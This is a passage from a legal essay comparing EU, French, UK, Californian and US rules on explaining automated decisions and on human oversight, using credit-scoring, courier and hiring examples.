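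The word "actually" matters because the Court in effect required a faithful explanation. It pointed out that if the agency had used one method for the operator and described another to CK, the agency had to explain the one that led to the refusal. The loan officer's invented remark about unsteady income would therefore not be enough.

CK would probably find it harder to detect an unfaithful explanation from the agency. The Vienna court had asked whether she must receive enough information to check the explanation herself, but the CJEU did not require that. It did confirm that she can see the data held about her, including the credit profile itself, and correct mistakes in them. An applicant can therefore find out if the lender has confused her with her sister, but she will probably need an authority or a court to investigate whether it has misdescribed its formula.

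A controller that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this. The authority or court may still limit the explanation, but it may not withhold everything.

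### Whether the GDPR forbids opaque systems

The GDPR does not ban systems that nobody can explain, but the CJEU held that a system's complexity does not release the controller from its duty to explain decisions. A company that lets an unexplainable system make significant decisions alone will therefore break the law as soon as it owes someone an explanation. This amounts to a ban on that use, although in practice little may happen until someone complains.

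The number of systems this affects depends on the minimum that counts as an explanation. The Court suggested that for a profile like CK's, it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company can give this kind of counterfactual explanation even for an opaque model, by changing the inputs and running the model again.

It is doubtful whether such an explanation describes the "principles actually applied", since two lenders with different rules can truthfully send the same letter. The Court left the national judge to decide whether such a letter is clear enough or the company must explain more. If such letters are generally enough, the GDPR rules out very few models. If the company must also tell applicants the main factors and how they combined, it has to understand its model considerably better.

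### The French Constitutional Council's decision of June 2018

French administrative law had detailed rules on algorithmic decisions before the GDPR applied. Under the Digital Republic Act of 2016, a public authority that bases an individual decision on an algorithm must say so in the decision and, under certain conditions, publish the rules of its main algorithms online. A minister set out these duties in an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

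A 2017 decree specifies what the authority must tell a person about her own case. An amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale lists the items: how the algorithm contributed to the decision; which data it processed and where they came from; the parameters and, where relevant, their weights, as applied to her situation; and the operations it carried out. CK could not claim the weights from the credit agency.

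In 2018 the French Parliament adapted national law to the GDPR and allowed authorities to take more individual decisions by algorithm alone. A group of senators challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, which can review French laws before they come into force. They feared that officials would give up their own judgement and that self-learning algorithms would apply rules that no authority had adopted. In the *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), the Council upheld the provision, relying on a series of safeguards.

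The decision must state that it is based on an algorithm, and the authority must tell the person the algorithm's main characteristics if she asks. If a protected secret prevents the authority from disclosing how the algorithm works, the authority may not base any individual decision on that algorithm alone. This rule is stricter than the CJEU's later one, under which a judge weighs the secret against the person's interest and the automated decision can stand.

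The person must also be able to appeal to the administration, which may not rely solely on the algorithm in its answer. She can then go to court, where the judge can demand the algorithm's characteristics. An algorithm that processes sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or political opinions, may not be the sole basis of a decision.

The Council also required the authority, as controller, to master the processing and how it changes over time well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the processing to her. It concluded that an authority therefore may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the controller's supervision and approval.

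This prohibition covers programs that revise their own rules, not all machine learning. Suppose a benefits office uses a program that retrains itself every night on the day's files. By Friday it may refuse an application that it would have granted on Monday, though no official has approved the change. The office may not let this program decide alone. If the office trains the program once, tests it, and has officials approve each new version, the program no longer revises its own rules and the prohibition does not apply.

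But the duty to explain still applies to the second program. If it is a neural network and nobody can explain in detail how it treated a particular applicant, the office lacks the mastery that the Council requires. French law therefore in effect forbids authorities from making fully automated decisions with a system that nobody can explain. The office may still use the program to advise an official who takes the decision, but must then give the applicant the information listed in the decree.

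Muller made her statement on 7 June, five days before the decision. There is no sign that either influenced the other, and the senators had already brought their case on 16 May. But under both, a machine may decide only if a person can explain its decisions, and both connect this ability with control, which Muller called being "in command" and the Council calls mastery of the processing.

The Council also settled several points that Muller's statement left open. The authority must be able to give the person concerned an explanation that covers her own case in detail. The ruling is binding, whereas Muller's condition was a proposal.

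Muller wanted people to take all high-risk decisions, whereas the Council set its limit by the kind of data. A French authority may therefore automate the refusal of a benefit that a family depends on, as long as it meets the conditions and processes no sensitive data. The authority must explain what the processing did, but this explanation need not show that the refusal was right. The family can dispute the refusal on appeal, and the administration must answer without relying on the algorithm alone.

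### Explanations for French doctors

France's 2021 bioethics law added Article L. 4001-3 to the Public Health Code, which requires designers to make sure that health professionals can understand how the algorithms in certain medical devices work. The article covers devices that contain an algorithm trained on large amounts of data, when a professional uses them for prevention, diagnosis or care.

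Patients are owed less under Berta's *Amendement n° 1042* (2021), which the Assemblée nationale adopted while debating the law. The professional must make sure the patient knows about the device's use and is told how its results were interpreted. Professionals get access to the patient data the device used and to its results. A patient can ask her doctor why the device gave a certain result, but the amendment does not entitle her to an answer.

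It is unclear how much designers must explain. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Quelle responsabilité pour le médecin*, the lawyer Cécile Théard-Jallu reads the rule strictly and says the manufacturer must be able to explain the decision process the machine adopted. On that reading, the manufacturer of Robbins's program for moles would have difficulty complying. But the rule concerns how the algorithm works, not why it gave a particular result, so a designer might argue that a general description of its training and accuracy is enough. The rule does not expressly prohibit devices that nobody can explain.

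A doctor has her own reasons to want the stricter reading. According to a March 2026 guide by the French data protection authority CNIL and the health authority HAS (CNIL, 2026), France has no special liability regime for professionals who use AI, so courts judge them under ordinary law. A doctor who sends a patient home because of a wrong result may therefore have to defend that choice herself, and the program's usual accuracy is a weak defence if the mole looked suspicious.

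### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to explanation even when a person takes the final decision. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* has the text as amended in July 2026. The right applies when a deployer, the body that uses an AI system, bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The list covers fields such as education, employment, policing and access to essential services. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that the list includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness.

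The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

If a loan officer refuses an application after seeing a score of 70, the lender might explain the system's role by telling the applicant that the system produced the score, that the officer saw it before opening the file, and that the lender's policy is to refuse anyone above 50 unless there is a good reason not to. The main elements of the decision might be the score, a missed payment and a new job. The applicant would then know whether to challenge the officer's judgement or the model.

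The applicant may not learn why the model gave her a score of 70. Article 86 does not expressly require an explanation of how the system reached its output, and a deployer could accurately describe the role of an opaque model in a few sentences. Such a description is easiest to accept if the loan officer had her own grounds for refusing. If the officer refused only because of the score, a description that ends with the score tells the applicant almost nothing about why she did not get the loan, and is hard to call meaningful. A court might then also require the deployer to disclose the factors behind the score. Apart from that possibility, Article 86 does not prohibit using a system that nobody can explain.

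It is also unclear how much the officer must have relied on the output for Article 86 to apply. The article refers to decisions taken "on the basis of" the output, while recital 171 of the Act refers to decisions based "mainly" on it. If the output was one of five considerations, the officer's decision may fit the first wording but not the second.

The article has three exceptions. It does not cover systems in critical infrastructure, such as those that manage road traffic or the water supply. EU or national law can also restrict the right, for instance to protect a police investigation. Finally, the article does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. The GDPR does so for fully automated decisions, and the Platform Work Directive does so for people who work through apps.

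### Whether Article 86 already applies

The AI Act as a whole applies from 2 August 2026, and the Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gives that date for the right to explanation. In July 2026, however, the EU postponed most duties for high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the postponement concerns Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. The right to explanation is in Chapter IX, as Article 86, so on a plain reading it has applied since August 2026.

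Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, and the provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III. A lender could argue that, because Section 1 is postponed, no system on the list is legally high-risk before December 2027, so Article 86 does not yet apply to any of them. An applicant could answer that Annex III already lists credit scoring, and that the legislators specified which provisions they were postponing and did not include Article 86.

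*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to a lack of technical standards and national authorities (recital 40). This reasoning favours the applicant, because a lender hardly needs a technical standard to tell her what part a score played in her refusal. But the postponed sections include the duty of providers, the companies that develop the systems, to give deployers usable information about them. Until that duty applies, a lender that bought its model may know too little to explain much.

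Older systems may be exempt from Article 86's duty to explain. Before the July amendment, *Article 111* applied the Act to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 only if the design of those systems changed significantly afterwards. The amending regulation keeps a similar grace period, and its recital 39 extends it to new units of the same type and model. If the grace period covers Article 86, a lender could owe no explanation under that article for a model it has used unchanged for years.

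In November 2024, well before Article 86 applied, a Sofia court asked the CJEU about it in a dispute between the telecoms company Yettel Bulgaria and a consumer (Official Journal of the European Union, *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sofiyski rayonen sad (Bulgaria)*, 2025). The questions, summarised in Covington's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), include whether a court can order a company to produce its source code and algorithm, and whether the consumer can demand a human review, possibly by a judge.

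In a second reference, C-245/25, the national court asks whether the right to an explanation is satisfied if an expert has verified the AI's result using professional skill and experience, according to EU Law Radar. An experienced credit specialist might review a file and agree that the applicant is a bad risk without knowing why the model rated the applicant that way. The applicant would not learn from this agreement what role the model played or what she could contest, so it seems a poor substitute for what Article 86 requires.

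The CJEU may never answer these questions. In May, while both references were pending, Smith (2026) argued in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that neither could succeed on the basis of Article 86, "at least not yet".

### The loan case under the three rules

The refused applicant's rights depend less on the model than on who used it and how. The table assumes that Article 86 already applies.

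| How the refusal came about | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | French ruling of 2018 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private lender's software refuses by itself | The lender must explain | Does not apply | Adds only what the GDPR does not already provide |
| A loan officer considers the score and makes up her own mind | Probably does not apply | Does not apply | The lender must explain the score's role and the main elements |
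| A bank refuses because of a score from a separate agency | The agency must explain the score | Does not apply | Unclear who must explain |
| A French public fund's software refuses by itself | The fund must explain | The fund must also have mastery of the system | Adds only what the GDPR does not already provide |

In the first case the lender could write, "You had missed a payment and had been in your job for less than a year. We refuse people only if both are true." This is short, faithful, and more useful than the formula, although the CJEU objected to complex formulas and many people could follow this simple one. The lender does not explain whether it is fair to refuse people for having both problems, and none of the three rules obliges it to defend that.

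The GDPR is least likely to cover the second case, which is why Article 86 was needed. If Article 86 does not apply before December 2027, an applicant whose officer really did weigh up the file will have no right to an explanation under any of the three rules until then, although she would have had one if the refusal had been fully automated.

In the third case, Article 86 gives her a right against a deployer that takes a decision. That may be neither company, because the agency runs the system but does not grant loans, and the bank that refuses the loan may only have bought the score. The GDPR works better here, because the SCHUFA judgment treats the agency's score as a decision if the bank draws strongly on it. The agency then has to explain the score, as Dun & Bradstreet had to for CK.

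Only the public fund has to consider whether it can explain its decisions before it starts using the software. Its formula uses two yes-or-no facts, so it can easily explain every refusal. If it replaces the formula with a network that uses hundreds of facts, and its staff cannot explain in detail how the network treated an applicant, it has to put an official in charge of the decisions or use a simpler model. A private lender could start using the same network immediately, and might try to meet its duty under the GDPR by telling each refused applicant what would have changed the result.

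## The duty of human oversight in EU law

EU law treats a lack of human oversight as a separate problem from a lack of explanation. A lender may be able to explain every loan refusal even if software made them all and no one looked at a file. The GDPR restricts decisions made by software alone, the AI Act requires that people be able to supervise high-risk systems, and a 2024 directive reserves certain decisions about couriers, drivers and other platform workers for humans.

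### Decisions that software takes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. Despite the word "right", she does not have to claim anything. The CJEU held in the SCHUFA case that the article prohibits such decisions in principle, whether or not anyone invokes it. A lender whose software refuses loans by itself therefore breaks the law with its first refusal, unless one of three exceptions applies:

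- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

If the lender relies on contract or consent, the applicant can obtain "human intervention", express her point of view and contest the decision. According to the CJEU, a national law that authorises automated decisions must provide at least these rights. To use sensitive data, such as health data, the lender would also need her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

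Under this arrangement, a person reviews a refusal only if the applicant objects. If the software refuses 1,000 people and 30 object, an employee looks at 30 files. Article 22 does not require her to know why the software refused them, although the lender has to explain this under Article 15. She might decide afresh from the documents, which would help a wrongly refused applicant more than an explanation would, or she might run the same model again and report the same score. The GDPR does not specify what the intervention must involve, but if rerunning the model were enough, the right to contest a decision would be worth very little.

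A lender can avoid Article 22 by having a person take the decision. Under guidelines that the EU's privacy regulators revised in 2018, that person's involvement must be meaningful, not a "token gesture", and she must have the authority and competence to change the result. If she routinely applies the software's results and has no real influence on them, the regulators still treat the decision as solely automated.

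It is hard to check from outside whether an officer influences the decisions. An officer who overturns 40 of the model's 400 refusals in a month clearly has some influence. One who overturns none may have read every file and agreed each time, or she may have confirmed the refusals without reading the files. To tell which, an authority would have to find out how long she spent on each file, what information she could see, and whether officers who disagreed with the model faced consequences.

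### When the score is already the decision

In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU found that the credit agency had already made the decision when it produced the score, so the court did not have to judge how carefully the bank's staff worked.

The Court applied three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. On the third condition, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score leads "in almost all cases" to the bank refusing the loan.

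The score therefore still counts as a solely automated decision even if a person at the bank signs the refusal. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* likewise concludes that human involvement made no difference, since the people involved followed the scores in almost all cases.

Whether the score plays the determining role depends on how the bank responds to a low one. If the bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, the score plays that role, even if the bank also turns down some people with good scores for other reasons. If it refuses 60 of every 100, the answer is much less clear, and the Court gave no threshold. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the referring court's description of how banks use the scores. Different evidence could lead to a different result. The same score might even be a decision when one bank uses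 it and only information when another does, and the agency calculating it may not know which.

The CJEU also wanted to prevent companies from avoiding Article 22 by dividing the work. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the prohibition and the safeguards would not cover the agency's score. Because the score counts as a decision, calculating it is unlawful unless an exception applies. German law may not provide one, since the Wiesbaden court observed that the German provision on scoring regulates only the use of a score, not its calculation.

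Dividing the work still causes difficulties for an applicant who asks for human intervention. An officer at the bank can grant the loan but may not know how the score was produced. The applicant may therefore also have to persuade an employee of the agency, who can correct the score but cannot grant the loan.

If a lender calculates its own scores and its officers almost always follow the model, their signatures probably do not take the refusals outside Article 22. The broad meaning of "decision" applies equally to this lender, and the regulators' test for token involvement supports the same conclusion. The Court's argument about a gap in protection does not apply, because it concerned three parties, whereas this lender has all the information and is responsible for the refusal.

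### The proposal of November 2025

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees' interests in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also saw the proposal as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

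The change most useful to companies concerned the word "necessary" in the exception for contracts. Barczentewicz (2026) explains in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the Commission wanted the article to clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. A strict court could otherwise rule out the exception for almost any loan, because loan officers decided on loans long before lenders had computers. The clarification would let a lender more safely use software to decide ordinary online applications without asking for consent.

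Governments in the Council of the EU, which must agree the law with the European Parliament, were reluctant. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council's first compromise text appeared to remove the changes to the structure of Article 22. The presidency's second text, presented in April 2026 and explained in the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the prohibition with limited exemptions and moved the clarification about contracts to a recital.

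The May version, as Barczentewicz describes it, kept the Commission's broader rewrite but restored the wording "right not to be subject". It also tasked the European Data Protection Board with specifying criteria for profiling decisions under Article 22. Barczentewicz, who wanted a more far-reaching reform, complains that this returns the question to regulators who read the GDPR too strictly. Regulators do gain influence, though people who want the ban kept will see that as an advantage. A lender could still cite the recital in court, so for ordinary online loans the compromise may give companies much of what the Commission had offered.

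The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Negotiations can start only when the Parliament has its own position, which Rudl reports should be in February. Article 22 therefore remains unchanged for now, and its prohibition still applies as the CJEU interpreted it in SCHUFA.

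### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The test under the GDPR is whether a person took part in a particular decision, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to supervise high-risk systems, whether those systems decide alone or only advise. The European Commission's *Article 14* has the text as it stood in July 2026.

The provider must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

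Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column applies each point to the lender.

| The overseer must be enabled to | What this could mean for a loan officer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | She knows that the model does badly with people who have just moved to the country, and she can see if refusals suddenly double |
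| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that people tend to accept a score without checking it |
| Interpret the output correctly, for example with the tools available | She knows what a score of 70 means |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can grant a loan to someone who scored 70 |
| Intervene, or halt the system safely with a "stop" button or similar procedure | She can stop refusals from going out, and staff take over the waiting applications |

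The fourth point covers most of what the 2019 Ethics Guidelines called human-in-command, but not the oversight of a system's wider social and economic effects. Article 14 is mostly about the person using the system, who may be able to ignore a score but rarely has a say in whether the lender should score people at all.

On automation bias, the article requires only awareness. An officer can know that people trust scores too much and still trust the next one, especially late in the day with 50 files to go. Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, criticised EU policy papers for ignoring earlier research on the shortcomings of human control. She also warned that once the law had made human oversight a procedural safeguard, it would become harder to question whether it works. The Act does mention one of the known shortcomings, but nothing in paragraph 4 obliges a provider to show that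 its overseers catch mistakes.

### Interpreting a score without explaining it

Suppose the provider's records show that 12 of every 100 borrowers who scored 70 later defaulted. A loan officer who takes a score of 70 to mean a 70% risk of default will overestimate the risk almost sixfold. Article 14 is meant to prevent this kind of mistake. But once the provider tells her the actual default rate, she can interpret the score correctly without knowing why this applicant received it.

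Article 13 of the Act, on the information that providers must give deployers, confirms that this is enough in principle. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover the system's accuracy, the circumstances in which it may create risks, and the oversight measures. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. This qualification suggests that the legislators did not expect every high-risk system to have such an ability.

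The two articles are therefore closer to the philosophers' tracing condition than to Muller's explanation condition. A loan officer, like the officer in charge of the drone gun, can have the understanding the articles require without being able to say why the system treated a particular applicant as it did.

A strict court might read Article 14 as requiring more than this. To decide whether to override a score, the officer often has to know what it already takes into account. Suppose the applicant sends a letter from her former bank admitting that the missed payment was the bank's mistake. If the officer doesn't know whether the missed payment raised the score, or by how much, she cannot tell whether the letter changes anything. The officer may also hold the applicant's new job against her without knowing that the model has already added points for it, and so count the same fact twice.

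With the simple formula, the officer could recalculate the score without the missed payment and get 20. With an opaque model, she might need a local explanation to do her job properly, and one could argue that without it she isn't "effectively" overseeing the system. This argument is plausible for systems that advise people on individual cases, but the wording is an obstacle because it mentions interpretation tools only as an example, and only those "available".

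### No decisions reserved for people

Article 14 does not reserve any decisions for people, although Muller's statement and the EESC's 2021 opinion both called for people to take certain decisions themselves. Under the Act, a high-risk system may refuse loans or reject job applicants automatically, provided that a suitable person can supervise it. Whether a lender may use a system this way depends on the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. Recital 61 of the Act, which is not binding, states that final decision-making in courts must remain "a human-driven activity".

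The same lender can thus fare differently under the two laws. If its software refuses people automatically while trained staff monitor the results and can reverse them, the lender may satisfy Article 14 but still need an exception under Article 22. If an officer instead decides every application on her own judgement, Article 22 probably does not apply, but the arrangement falls short of what Article 14 is meant to achieve if nobody has told her that the model is unreliable for recent immigrants.

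The strictest rule in Article 14 requires people to check the system's output in every case, rather than only be able to check it. It applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a wanted person from camera footage of a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

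The value of a second check depends on whether the two people make different mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 10 of every 100 false matches and their errors are independent, only about one false match in 100 gets past both, but if the same lookalikes fool both people, all 10 do. Requiring them to check "separately" should help because the second person is less likely to defer to the first, although it cannot help with two faces that nearly anyone would confuse.

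The two people who verify a face match don't have to explain it. They can compare the two photographs without knowing which features the software relied on, and this is probably a better check than an explanation. It works because people can judge faces for themselves. They couldn't check a prediction about a loan applicant the same way, because they can't tell by looking at her whether she will repay.

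EU or national law can set the rule aside as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a mistaken match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

### The overseer's employer

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. The oversight measures that the provider designs under Article 14 depend on this. If a lender bought a well-designed system with an override button, but required a manager's signature for every override and counted overrides against its officers' targets, the officers would have little authority to use the button.

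Article 26 leaves much of how human oversight works to the deployer. It does not set a maximum number of cases per overseer or a minimum time for each, and it does not protect an overseer from being dismissed for stopping a profitable system too often. The "support" it requires may include enough time to do the work, but a court would have to decide that.

The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and suspend its use if the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it. This duty is closer to being in command in the organisational sense, because it falls on the company rather than on the employee watching the system.

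### A duty postponed, without a finished standard

In 2026 the EU postponed the part of the Act that contains Articles 13, 14 and 26. These articles will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and, according to Barczentewicz, to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* notes that the legislators adopted the change on 29 June 2026, separately from the contested amendments to the GDPR. The legislators did not rewrite Article 14.

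Providers are supposed to learn what "effectively overseen" means in practice mainly from technical standards. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act, including one on human oversight. Once the EU has published a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. But the EU postponed the duties partly because standards were lacking, and in July 2026 providers still could not rely on this presumption.

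Article 96 of the Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. Some national authorities have issued their own guidance without waiting for the Commission's. For example, the Spanish supervisory agency for AI, AESIA, has a guideline on human oversight based on the Act's text of June 2024. It is useful to providers in Spain, but authorities in other member states need not interpret Article 14 the same way.

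Bureaucracy is only part of the reason the standard is difficult to write. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a continuing challenge in defining when oversight is effective, when overseers recognise automation bias, and when they understand a system's limitations well enough. It also predicts that processes for testing compliance will be complex to develop.

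Some parts of the duty are easy to test. An inspector can press the stop button, read the instructions and ask for training certificates. The lender could test whether officers notice errors by mixing 50 files with deliberately wrong scores into their normal work and counting how many they correct. Correcting 45 would be reassuring and correcting 5 would not, but somebody would have to decide whether 30 is enough. A standard that covers only the easy parts would let a lender comply even if its officers confirmed every score.

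### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) goes further than either of the general laws but protects far fewer people. It covers digital labour platforms, which are companies that use automated systems and an app or website to organise paid work, such as delivering meals or driving passengers. Most of its rules on algorithms protect self-employed people as well as employees.

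The Platform Work Directive's rules on oversight, in Article 10, resemble those of the AI Act but are more concrete. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee the effects of individual decisions that automated systems take or support. These staff need competence, training and authority, expressly including the authority to override automated decisions, and the directive protects them from dismissal or other punishment for doing this work. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate the effects of such decisions together with workers' representatives. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, or violations of people's rights, it must take the necessary steps, which can include changing the system or no longer using it.

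Article 10 also requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a person's contract or account, or any other decision that is equally harmful to that person. A platform's software may flag a courier for suspected fraud, but it may not suspend her account on its own.

Article 11 gives a person the right to an explanation, without undue delay, of any decision that an automated system took or supported. The platform must also give her access to a contact person with whom she can discuss and clarify "the facts, circumstances and reasons" that led to the decision. The contact person must have the competence, training and authority for the task. For the most serious decisions, such as closing an account or refusing to pay for work, the platform must give her a written statement of reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. She can ask for a review, and the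 platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

Suppose an app records that a courier made repeated detours, and a model concludes that she is working for a competitor at the same time. A platform employee must decide whether to close her account. If he closes it, she must have the written reasons by that day. She can then tell the contact person that a bridge was closed that week and all the detours went round it. If she received only a score, or a notice that she had broken the terms of service, she would not know that the bridge mattered.

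This directive is the EU rule closest to Muller's statement as a whole, because it contains a version of both halves. It reserves the decisions with the gravest consequences for people, and it lets software take others, such as who gets the next delivery, as long as a competent human being can discuss the reasons with the person affected. Muller did not specify whom that human being must talk to. The French ruling of 2018 is closer to the explanation condition alone, because it forbids an authority to automate a decision with a system it has not mastered.

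Still, the directive only requires a platform to explain its system's decisions when asked. It does not make the ability to explain them a condition for using the system. A platform that allocates deliveries with a network nobody understands breaks the law only when a courier asks why she has had so little work and the contact person cannot tell her. In practice that could happen within days, since couriers compare their earnings.

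Under the directive, the person who makes a decision and the person who explains it may also be different people. A manager could close the courier's account because of a model he does not understand, and a colleague in another office could explain the decision to her afterwards. Muller, as reported, connected the ability to explain with being in command, but this manager would have decided without an explanation.

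The directive also does not specify how much thought the manager must give each decision. If he closes 240 accounts in an eight-hour day, he has two minutes for each. A court might well conclude that the software is making those decisions, as the CJEU did with SCHUFA's scores. The written reasons could provide evidence. If all 240 statements contain the same sentence, it will be hard to argue that a person considered each case.

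Article 11 also does not apply to self-employed people who count as "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on fairness towards companies that sell through online platforms. Because the directive is limited to platforms, a supermarket cashier whose shifts are set by an algorithm has only her rights under general law, even if the algorithm controls her work as strictly as any delivery app would. In March 2026, the EESC called for explainable systems throughout the workplace, which would extend similar protection to her.

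Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and they may protect workers better than it requires. If a state is late, a courier generally cannot rely on the directive against a private platform, though national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. If that does not protect her, she might have to fall back on Article 22 of the GDPR, which would let her appeal to a human but would not guarantee that a human had made the decision to close her account.

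## Explanation and human involvement in frameworks outside the EU

In California and the United Kingdom, legal requirements depend largely on whether a person was sufficiently involved in a decision. American credit law focuses on the reasons a refused applicant receives, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Colorado, South Korea, Canada and a new treaty on platform work require some human involvement and some explanation. Most of these rules are more recent than Muller's statement, but the American duty to give reasons dates from the 1970s and is close to her explanation condition.

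### When a person counts as involved

California's regulations on automated decisions cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. The state's privacy agency and its Office of Administrative Law have approved them, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. The law firm Littler, which writes for employers, says the regulations take effect on 1 January 2027 and generally apply only to medium-sized and large for-profit employers.

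Technology substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output to make a decision without "human involvement". The definition of that term, which Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes, requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision. The reviewer must also analyse the output together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis. A reviewer who sees only a score therefore fails the test, even if she has the authority to change the decision.

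In the earlier example, a manager reads only the ten applications that a program ranked highest out of 500. She is probably involved enough in those ten decisions, but nobody reads the other 490 applications, so the employer rejects those people on the program's output alone. On a plain reading, the regulations cover those rejections even though a manager makes the final choice. To avoid this, the employer would need someone to read the other 490 applications, which would take about 41 hours at five minutes each.

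If the regulations apply, the employer must assess the risks, notify applicants before using the program, and respect certain rights to opt out and obtain information. Mondaq's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* describes a right to meaningful information about the system's logic, inputs and outputs, and an opportunity to appeal and request human review.

An employer with enough human involvement in its decisions is exempt from all these requirements, under what National Law Review calls the "human involvement" exception. If a manager rejects an applicant after considering both her CV and a low score from the program, these regulations give her no right to learn the reasons for the score, and the manager may not know them either. Herbert, the manager in Baum and colleagues' hiring example, would count as involved even if he could not tell whether the program had discriminated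 against April, the applicant.

British law uses a vaguer test. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR, and under the new Article 22A a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The same test applies to the police and other law enforcement bodies under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), a part of the Data Protection Act whose new wording came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Anyone applying the test there must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which includes scoring people on their likely behaviour. A loan officer who relies heavily on a credit score thus has a weaker claim to be meaningfully involved, but the law doesn't specify how much reliance is too much.

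In draft guidance quoted by Inside Privacy (2026), the ICO describes Britain's reform of its rules on automated decisions as a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A British lender can now let software refuse an ordinary loan even if the applicant has not consented and the automated decision is not necessary for a contract, although stricter conditions apply to sensitive data. The lender must tell the applicant about the decision and let her put her case, contest the refusal and obtain human intervention. A British lender therefore has less reason than a German one to have an employee sign refusals just to make it look as if a person decided.

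The ICO published its draft guidance on automated decision-making on 31 March 2026. The previous version will stay available until the new one is final, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* expected the final guidance later that year, followed by a statutory code of practice. It calls software that screens CVs or ranks candidates a textbook example of automated decision-making.

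Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* summarises the position for employers: a human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome. An employee who reviews rejections only when candidates complain would therefore provide one of the safeguards without having been involved in the original decisions.

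The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, which suggests they find it hard to tell what counts as meaningful. A list like California's is easier to follow, but it is also easier to satisfy formally without meaningful involvement.

### The reasons for a refusal of credit

An American lender that refuses a credit application must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, and it applies whether a person or a program refused the loan. Under Regulation B, the lender cannot simply tell the applicant that her score was too low, but the official commentary does not require it to describe how or why a factor counted against her.

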